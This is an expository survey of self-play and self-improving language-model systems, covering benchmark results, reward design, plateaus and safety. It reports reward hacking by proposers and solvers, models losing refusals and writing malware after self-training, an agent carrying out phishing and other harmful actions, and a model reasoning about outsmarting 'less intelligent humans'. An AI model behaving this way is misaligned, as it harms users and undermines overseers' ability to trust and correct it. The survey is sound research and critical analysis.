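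| Base model | Before (%) | R-Zero (%) | Absolute Zero (%) | SPICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

The tests covered mathematics and general reasoning, and SPICE's documents suited both, while Absolute Zero practised only on code. Comparing SPICE with and without its documents gives a closer match. On the smallest Qwen model, it scored 43.9% with them and 40.7% without, so the documents account for about 3 points of the gain.

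Documents also provide a weaker check than Python does. A rule compares the solver's answer with the proposer's, but nothing confirms that the proposer's answer is correct. A model that misreads a text could put its error into the answer key, as Chauhan's model did with its programs. The documents are also human data, though nobody had to turn them into questions.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to long answers, including summaries, plans and creative writing. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia document. A judge, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the document and writes a rubric of specific points that a good answer should contain. The solver, which isn't given the document, searches for information and writes an answer. Its main reward is the share of rubric points that the judge finds in the answer. The proposer's reward is highest when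 the solver's answers contain half of the points on average.

After three rounds, the average score on eight tests of open-ended work rose from 24.4% to 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7% to 43.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 30.7% to 38.5% for OLMo-3-7B. Training on about 9,000 selected prompts gave 33.4%, 41.5% and 39.0%, respectively. Another language model graded these tests, so the scores have some of the same uncertainty as the training reward.

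The quality of the rubrics mattered more than the quality of the marking. Writing the rubrics with a 4B model instead of the 8B judge lowered the score by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left out specific facts, so any answer on the right topic could satisfy its criteria. Varying the marking model's size from 4B to 32B changed the average by only 0.7 points.

SCOPE also needs a data gate, in which the judge rejects tasks that are unrelated to the document or that refer to things the solver could not identify. Without this check, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks, and Qwen3-8B finished at 37.4%, slightly below where it had started. *G-Zero* (2026), which describes another self-play system for open-ended writing, also calls robust filtering essential.

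But here the gate was not enough. The judge tended to score long answers higher, so SCOPE reduces the reward for answers over a certain length. When the researchers removed that penalty and kept the gate, the solver wrote increasingly long answers, cut back its reasoning to make room for them, and ended at 32.8%. Pu and colleagues found that a strict gate made every reward they tried safe, but they tried only rewards for short answers that either match or don't. When a judge scores the answers, the solver can also exploit the judge's bias, even on good tasks.

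The proposer has to keep learning as well. When the researchers froze it after the first round, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when both roles trained. The solver's average rubric score rose to 0.71, so the tasks had become too easy for it. OpenSIR did even worse with a proposer frozen from the start, scoring 25.9% in mathematics, barely above the untrained model.

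This seems to conflict with Absolute Zero, which lost only 1.4 points when its proposer received no reward. The results probably differ because Absolute Zero's proposer was never frozen. It shared its parameters with the solver, so it kept changing as the solver learned, and it saw new examples as the store of tasks grew.

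## Self-Guided Self-Play: how far a long run keeps improving

Most of the self-play systems described so far stopped improving early, including Pu and colleagues' Python loop, which had accurate rewards and a strict data gate. Yet self-play seems to have no built-in limit, because the proposer can always write a harder problem once the solver catches up. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start from the same view, that "in principle, nothing bounds" what such systems can learn, and test how far one can improve in practice.

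Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) proves theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The solver therefore never earns a reward for a false proof. But Lean does not check whether a theorem was useful practice, and over a long run a proposer can learn to write theorems that are difficult but do little to improve the solver. SGS adds a third role, the *guide*, which scores the quality of the proposer's theorems.

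### Stepping stones to unsolved theorems

SGS tries to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. The targets come from a public collection of problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed theorems that existing provers found easy, and others that appeared to be false. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean. Each round has three steps:

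1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes 8 attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on its own reward.

The proposer's reward is a product:

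R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It drops to zero if every attempt fails, or if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The guide's part is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole guide score to zero. Some invented examples show how the two parts combine:

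| Proposed theorem | Successes out of 8 | R_solve | Relevance | Complexity | R_guide | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and fairly simple | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Simple but off the subject | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Related but convoluted | 1 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal but too hard | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

None of these has redundant assumptions. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a theorem has to do reasonably well on both.

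The guide is a copy of the original model that was trained on 2,048 examples to give its scores in the right format and then frozen. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the theorems from a long test run and rewrote the guide's prompt to penalise them. Human judgment about what makes a good practice theorem therefore entered the training signal through the prompt, although the guide applied the criteria.

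### What 200 rounds achieved

The main run lasted over 200 rounds and produced more than 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues measured progress by the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once, and fitted a curve to it:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts generated so far, R₀ is the initial share, and A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply it rises. With B = 1, the curve would be 90% of the way from R₀ to A after 9 × C_mid attempts and 99% after 99 × C_mid.

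The fitted asymptote for SGS was 67.1%, 7% higher than for the best run of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 6.3 million generations, SGS had also proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each target (pass@4).

The second result is less surprising given how much more practice SGS had. By then it had generated about 1,900 attempts per target, counting those at the proposer's theorems, and had trained on the results, while the larger model had only four attempts and no such practice. The comparison shows how much concentrated practice can achieve on a fixed set of problems. It doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover in general, because Bailey and colleagues measured progress only on the targets that SGS was training on.

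Better evidence comes from the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million generations. SGS solved almost 10% of them in 8 million generations, progressing steadily from the start. A second or longer run of ordinary training might also have solved some of them, so the gain may not be due entirely to SGS.

These counts also show that the 67.1% asymptote extrapolates beyond what SGS solved. Ordinary training solved the other 1,977 targets, or 59.5%. Even if SGS solved all of those plus a tenth of the rest, its total would be under 64%. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the asymptote varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about any smaller difference between methods.

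The fit cannot be used to determine whether self-play is bounded, because this type of curve has a ceiling whatever the data look like, and the share of targets solved cannot exceed 100% anyway. The run does show that self-play can keep making progress for far longer than earlier systems did, though at a slowing rate.

### What kept the run going

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of SGS one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the guide, the asymptote fell from 67.1% to 65.5%. The difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of the fit, but the full SGS was also ahead at every point in training.

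The effect on the theorems was much clearer. After about 4 million generations, the proposer without a guide began to write far more theorems that the solver could train on, but they didn't help it solve more targets. Over 80% of these theorems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. To prove "A or B or C", the solver only has to prove one of the three. The proposer could presumably make a theorem harder by including an easy alternative among difficult ones, without requiring any new mathematics. The theorems earned high difficulty scores through reward hacking, while Lean still checked the proofs correctly.

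Tying each theorem to an unsolved target mattered more than the guide. When the proposer had neither a target nor a guide, SGS did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though many of the theorems were suitably difficult. With only the guide removed, SGS still beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a wide margin. *CompassPlay* also found that tasks of suitable difficulty are not always useful.

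There is some evidence that the proposed theorems worked as stepping stones. For the last 300 targets it proved, the solver trained on more of a target's related theorems as it got closer to proving that target. But a solver improving for any other reason would also be able to prove more of those theorems.

Freezing the proposer prevents it from learning to write convoluted theorems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also used a fixed model to propose problems. In Bailey's experiment, a frozen proposer did better than no proposer but worse than one that learned without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer could write, and fewer of them were useful.

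The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, scores each answer against its group. The solver's entropy collapsed, so its 8 attempts at a theorem tended to all succeed or all fail. Neither outcome gives the proposer any reward, so it had almost no signal to learn from, and the asymptote was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. SGS's usual update rule, which ignores theorems the solver proves more than half the time, kept the entropy stable.

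SGS therefore needed people to choose the targets, a fixed proof checker to supply the reward, and a fixed guide to steer the proposer. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide to favour theorems that soon lead to a solved target.

### Self-play from random weights

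SGS began with a model that had already learned a lot of mathematics from people, whereas the networks in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* begin with random parameters and never train on human data. The proposer writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can, in principle, express any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, and the solver learns to predict the next byte. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so the system needs no gate to reject broken programs.

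The researchers first considered rewarding the proposer for sequences that the solver found hard to predict. But a proposer can make any sequence harder by inserting random bytes, which is the noisy-television problem again. They instead chose a reward for sequences that continue what the solver has recently been learning:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ δ⟩|

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the solver's error on the new sequence y. The vector δ is the difference between the solver's current parameters and its parameters halfway through training so far, and P rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

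Suppose the solver has two parameters, P changes nothing, and δ is (2, 0), so all the recent learning has been in the first parameter:

| Sequence | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a pattern that the solver is learning | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.0 |
| Already mastered | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 |
| Random bytes | (0, 0.6) | 0 |

The reward resembles Schmidhuber's learning progress. It is also close to the reward in *CompassPlay*, but uses the solver's own history instead of reference problems written by people.

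Within 512 rounds, the proposer had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Picking programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to find any one of these. The proposer also kept getting more useful. When the researchers trained new 1-million-parameter models on equal-sized collections of its programs, the models whose collections included later programs predicted real text, audio and images better.

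The main result is a set of scaling curves, which show how the solver's error on real data falls as the computing budget C grows:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is a floor on the error that extra computing power cannot lower. The model had never trained on any text, yet its α for web text was 0.123. At that rate, ten times the computing power removes about 25% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 280 times as much. Published exponents for models that train directly on text are lower, from 0.048 to 0.099. Self-play also scaled much faster than random programs did.

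However, a similar exponent means only that the error above the floor shrinks at a similar rate. The floor should be higher for self-play, because no amount of it can teach a model facts about a particular world, such as the vocabulary of English. The models also learned more about text and code from a hand-designed grammar than from self-play, though less about images, music and speech.

Each curve shows the lowest error that any model, checkpoint or combination of models achieved for a given budget, not the progress of a single run. The curves therefore show that a larger budget produces a better model, but not that one model can keep training itself indefinitely. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used their error on real text and DNA to choose the training settings. Improvement is also bounded in the fitted formula, because the error never falls below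 E.

Self-play may be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. A model first trained by self-play needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for a model starting from random parameters. However, the gap between the two models' errors had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison doesn't count the self-play training itself.

### Why later rounds add less

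The size of the model may affect how soon self-play levels off. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, trained models to use software tools, such as a function that books flights. The proposer writes a request, a list of tools and the correct call, and the solver has to produce that call. Three rounds gave the following average scores:

| Model | Before (%) | After three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
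| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0 | 48.5 |

Over five rounds of training, the smaller models typically peaked around the third and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B model was still improving at the end. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that larger models reach their limits later. R-Zero's larger models also improved for more rounds. But the 1.5B model nearly caught up with the 3B model in three rounds, so the 3B model may have been learning more slowly. Five rounds are too few to tell whether its limit is higher.

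Training the proposer mattered here too, as freezing it lowered the 1.5B model's score by 6.2 points. Using one set of parameters for both roles lowered scores by 17.4 points, which Acikgoz and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the two roles' updates. Absolute Zero also shares parameters between roles but still made large gains, so the conflict may depend on the kind of task.

Repeated training can fail even when the rewards are accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which a model went through several successive training campaigns on code. Its first-attempt success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero. Unlike in the rise and fall under confidence rewards, the reward here correctly identified working code. Penalties for moving too far from earlier versions of the model did not prevent the collapse. In SGS, the solver's success rate on the targets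 rose steadily throughout the run, so such a collapse is not inevitable.

A more general explanation for plateaus is that self-generated data eventually contains nothing new that the solver can learn. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) observe that a model that writes, solves and marks its own problems is only processing what is already in its parameters. Processing cannot add information in the standard mathematical sense, but it can turn information the model could not use into a form it can learn from. For example, a model can easily multiply two large primes to create a factoring problem that is much harder to solve than to write.

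To measure what a solver could learn from a set of data X, they use a quantity called *epiplexity*. Of all the predictive models P that fit within a given size and computing budget, it takes the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the data after compression with the model. Epiplexity is the first term, |P|, for the best model. The sequence 010101… needs only a tiny model, so it has low epiplexity. Coin tosses also have low epiplexity, because no model can compress them and their whole length falls in the second term. Data have high epiplexity only if they contain many regularities that the solver can detect.

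Liu and colleagues argue that improvement lasts only if the solver's progress feeds back into the proposer and verifier, the model's size or thinking time grows, and the system seeks out new information. They ran self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task and found that epiplexity fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. The solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive.

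Their diagnosis fits R-Zero. It also fits SGS, whose human-made targets brought in outside information. The three requirements are less well supported. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, epiplexity rose steadily as the proposer trained, even though the networks never grew and the system never looked for outside data. Those networks were tiny and started with no knowledge, so they may have been far from any limit. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure and that learnable structure need not be useful for any particular task.

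Even a system with plenty left to learn needs a way to identify improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian B. (2026) considers an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update to an agent, and proves that, for programs in general, no gate that always finishes can both reject every update that isn't an improvement and find an improvement whenever one exists. Guarantees are possible in restricted settings, such as a fixed set of tests, but they cover only what the tests measure. Suppose each update lets an agent solve one more problem on the test but two fewer outside it. The gate would accept every update while the agent got steadily worse. SGS avoids the general problem by counting proofs of a fixed set of theorems, but that count would not reveal a loss of ability elsewhere.

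### AI that speeds up AI research

None of these self-play systems shows recursive improvement, since their gains mostly shrink as training goes on. The strongest evidence of something closer to recursive improvement comes from a different loop, in which AI models help a laboratory's staff write code and run experiments for the next model. People still choose the goals, and the next model can gain from new training methods, better data and more computing power. A plateau in self-play would not stop this loop, so faster research would not show that self-play has no limits.

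METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this loop at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

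The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other laboratories reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

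If the estimate is right, AI is already making AI research considerably faster. For the improvement to be recursive, the resulting better models must speed up research further. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed constant, progress would be faster but not recursive. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will continue, which a single estimate of the pace cannot establish.

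Chen and colleagues were more cautious in their July 2026 survey. They found that the need for outside information, the tendency to collapse and the cost of computing still limited every measurable form of recursive improvement. They think completely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be completely closed, and nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough. Their clearest example of gains feeding back into AI development is AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that found faster methods for the company's own AI infrastructure.

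They also suggest that lasting gains may come mainly from a growing stock of tested methods and skills, while a model's underlying ability rises much more slowly. But the survey predates METR's estimate, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they saw only work that laboratories chose to publish.

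## Safety behaviour before and after self-training

Rewarding an agent for particular tasks can also change its behaviour outside those tasks. For example, a model that practises only programming may become more willing to write malware when asked. People who choose the practice material can look for such effects and add examples to counter them. This is harder when the agent writes its own material, and some researchers argue that a truly open-ended system would be difficult to steer at all.

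### The argument from novelty

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between creativity and control. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, restate the problem using Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Put together, the argument is:

1. People use open-ended search to find results that they cannot specify in advance.
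2. They can therefore set the incentives and conditions of the search, but not the properties of what it produces.
3. A search that keeps producing novel results will eventually produce some that nobody could have predicted from the earlier ones.
4. A safety test covers only results that exist already or that the testers can predict.

Therefore, neither well-chosen incentives nor a safety test passed at one time can guarantee that later results will be safe.

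The second premise depends on how indirect the incentives are. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but someone running an open-ended search has to guess which conditions will lead to something useful. The agents that the search produces may also acquire aims of their own. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of biological evolution, which favoured only survival and reproduction but produced human intelligence, as well as desires that people can satisfy without reproducing, for instance by using birth control.

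For the last two premises, Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of a result A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where h(A) is the harm that A does and M_t is everything an observer has learned by time t. A result counts as acceptably safe if its risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if one result falls below the threshold and a later one exceeds it.

The conclusion follows but is modest, since a system that proved new theorems forever would be unpredictable and probably harmless. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values. Ecoffet and colleagues give examples on both sides. People can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced, as when breeders turned wolves into dogs and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer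 bees", and the cane toads released in Australia damaged its ecology without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Absolute Zero is only partly open-ended, because it writes its own tasks but people fixed the task types and reward formulas. Researchers can still use it to check for one risk raised in the argument, that a safety result may go out of date as training continues.

### Fewer refusals after training

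*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four Absolute Zero models before and after self-training on three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (over 21,000). Other language models judged whether each answer was safe. The two coder models were also tested on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe (%) | HEx-PHI, safe (%) | SALAD-Bench, safe (%) | RedCode-Gen, refused (%) |
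|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell after self-training. Some of the smaller changes could be chance, since 4.5 points on HarmBench is only 18 answers, but SALAD-Bench is large enough that chance can't explain its falls of 6 to 9 points. The most striking change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterwards.

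HEx-PHI's judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted every score below 5 as safe, so a muddled answer to a harmful request can pass even though it isn't a refusal. The same model may fail once training has taught it to answer properly, so some of the decline may reflect greater competence rather than less caution. This doesn't explain the RedCode-Gen results, which count only clear refusals, though a model that stops refusing may still write malware that doesn't work.

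To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and repeated the HarmBench test every 10 steps. The safe rate fell gradually throughout the run.

They found similar declines in two systems that started from models with more training than a base model. One was AgentGen, which uses language models to generate environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on attempts at those tasks. The agent started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and its safe rate fell on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases for agents.

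SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, and a separate curriculum generator sets it harder tasks as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The share of cases in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%:

| Type of case | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 18.2 | 71.4 |
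| Phishing emails | 55.6 | 72.7 |
| Multimedia | 60.0 | 91.7 |
| Operating system | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Social media | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recaptcha | 44.4 | 12.5 |

The original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions. When a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers on social media, it opened an image editor and began the task. Shao and colleagues write that its caution about phishing sites was "completely lost", but the 71.4% figure doesn't quite support that. The percentages for each category are also rough, because the 140 cases were spread over ten categories.

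SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in the image editor GIMP also rose, from 23.1% to 42.3%, so it could complete more of the harmful tasks. But GPT-4o also judged the agent's intentions to be unsafe more often in most categories.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero had already reported a different kind of warning sign. At step 132 of training, its Llama-3.1-8B model was acting as proposer and reasoning about what program to write. Its reasoning included a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function meant "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They saw several such passages from the Llama model and acknowledged that they had not worked out how to manage a self-improving system safely.

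The passage is probably less sinister than it sounds. The proposer's prompt contains instructions to write a program whose output or input is hard to deduce, and describes the result as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". The reward also favours tasks that the solver usually fails. A plan to outsmart the reader nearly restates these instructions, though they do not mention "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues did not report how often the untrained Llama model wrote such things given the same prompt, so the example does not show that self-training caused them.

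### Self-generated tasks or just more training?

Shao and colleagues' results show that models became less safe during self-training, but not that writing their own tasks was the cause. The Absolute Zero models began as base models, with little safety training to lose. The results for AgentGen and SEAgent weaken this objection, but a second one applies to every system they tested, because earlier studies had found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals.

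An experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that the update rule strongly affects safety. They found nothing harmful in the tasks and solutions the 7B coder had generated, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the correct solutions. The copy's safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning. The tasks came from the same self-play run in both cases, so the difference came from how the model learned from them.

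Separating the effect of self-generated tasks would take at least three copies of one model, trained with the same update rule for the same number of steps:

- **Self-play.** The first copy proposes and solves its own tasks, as in Absolute Zero.
- **Replay.** The second copy only solves the tasks that the first one wrote, in the same order.
- **Human tasks.** The third copy solves Python tasks written by people, in the same formats and of similar difficulty.

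If all three lost their refusals at the same rate, the cause would be further training of any kind. If only the first two did, the cause would be the content of the self-generated tasks. If only the first did, the cause would be learning to propose tasks. The experiment should start from a model with thorough safety training and include several runs of each kind, because single runs can differ by chance.

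Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The nearest evidence is in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems written by people. It tested the models on five sets of harmful prompts and reports that training maintained or improved safety. One of these models, like one of Absolute Zero's, started from Qwen2.5-7B. The different results could mean that self-generated tasks add a risk, but they could also be due to the two teams' different harmful prompts, training algorithms or prompt templates, or to Cho and colleagues' training runs stopping early.

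Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways. Response type r has probability p(r), chance of success g(r) and chance of being safe s(r). As in He and colleagues' sharpening theorem, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each p(r) by a weight, here w(r) = e^(g(r)/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The size of the resulting change in safety is at most

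|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far safety and the weight rise and fall together. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose the model refuses a harmful request half the time. If neither refusing nor complying can earn a reward, both have the same weight and the refusal rate stays the same. If complying always earned 1 and refusing earned 0, then with β = 1 the refusal rate would fall to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

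Like the sharpening theorem, this theory treats each prompt separately. Mathematics training does not reward a model for complying with harmful requests, so the theory predicts no change in how the model responds to them. It therefore does not account for the worry that practice on harmless tasks will change a model's responses to harmful ones.

Results for human-written tasks are also unsettled. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists greater susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) among the main threats from this kind of training.

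The most likely explanation is that self-training weakens refusals mostly for the same reason that other narrow training can. In Absolute Zero, every reward comes from completing a task, so the model is never rewarded for refusing. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly traces the loss of safety in another group of agents to their experience carrying out tasks. Self-generated tasks do clearly change the opportunity to intervene. A team that assembles its own training set can include harmful requests with refusals as the right answer, whereas Absolute Zero's proposer isn't rewarded for writing any.

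### Attempts to restore or monitor safety

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the 7B base model after self-training by training it on 1,000 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The model's safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. They describe the recovery as incomplete, but the remaining gap is only five answers out of 400. They reported the repair only for the base model. The 7B coder, which had lost nearly all its refusals of malware requests, would have been a harder test. The repair also uses human data, which self-training was supposed to avoid.

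They recommend testing each update for safety before it takes effect and keeping earlier versions to return to. Gradual decline is hard to catch this way. If a safe rate falls by 7 points over 200 steps, the drop every 10 steps is about 0.35 points, or one or two HarmBench answers. A check that compared each version only with the previous one would probably approve them all, so each version has to be compared with the original model. Sheth and colleagues go further, suggesting overseers that adapt alongside the system and limits on how much its products may change at each step, but these are untested research proposals. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, November 2026) still treated trustworthy self-play as a direction for future work.

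Much of the later research concerns agents that change their instructions, memory or tools but not their parameters. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), for example, describes agents that save an unsafe success as a reusable skill. In *SEABench* (September 2026), Das, Viswanathan and colleagues criticised Shao and colleagues for comparing overall scores without showing that self-modification caused particular failures. Their benchmark pairs each self-modifying agent with a copy that cannot modify itself. The benchmark has 48 task sequences set in the files of a fictional user, including emails, medical records and finances. In each sequence, the self-modifying agent first works through five ordinary tasks, receives feedback and may update itself. The researchers then switch off updating and give both agents five new tasks that test safety. If only the self-modifying agent fails, another language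 model checks whether an earlier update caused the failure.

The tests used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. With one exception, the self-modifying agents completed more of the later tasks than their fixed copies. With every model and every kind of update, the judge also attributed some safety failures to an update, such as disclosing information the recipient did not need. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning caught unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

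The pairing improves on a comparison of overall scores, but the failure rates do not measure how common such failures would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept safety tests that the fixed agent passed and then rewrote them to find versions that the self-modifying agent failed. Das and colleagues compare the process to red teaming, where testers look for failures. Kimi K2.5 was one of the models tested, and it also rewrote the tasks and served as judge.

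SEABench gives tasks to agents that change their own instructions and compares them with fixed copies that do not learn. This comparison can link a failure to an agent's updates, but it cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of choosing what to learn. SEABench therefore also leaves the gap in the evidence on Absolute Zero unfilled.

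## DiscoRL, SEAL and self-rewarding models: systems that produce their own training signal

Absolute Zero's model writes its own tasks but controls neither its reward nor the rule that turns rewards into parameter changes. Among other systems, self-rewarding language models score their own answers, SEAL writes its own training examples and settings, DiscoRL learns the update rule, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program around a language model. All four still depend on something they cannot change. Chen and colleagues consider the stakes highest when systems rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review, and they found few examples of this.

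### Self-rewarding models: the model as its own judge

Developers often train language models to follow instructions with a reward model, a separate network that learns from human preferences and then stays frozen. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve too, so they had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and score them. It first trained on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Each later round has four steps:

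1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, using a fixed rubric that covers relevance, completeness, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair for direct preference optimisation.

| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Judge agrees with people on which of two answers is better (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
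|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting examples only) | 9.9 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 picked the winners, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so length may explain part of the gain. The researchers also preferred the later versions in a small blind test. But accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third rounds. The model's improvement as a judge is small, and Yuan and colleagues measured it on answers written by people. That does not show how well the judge scores answers from a model trained to get high scores from it.

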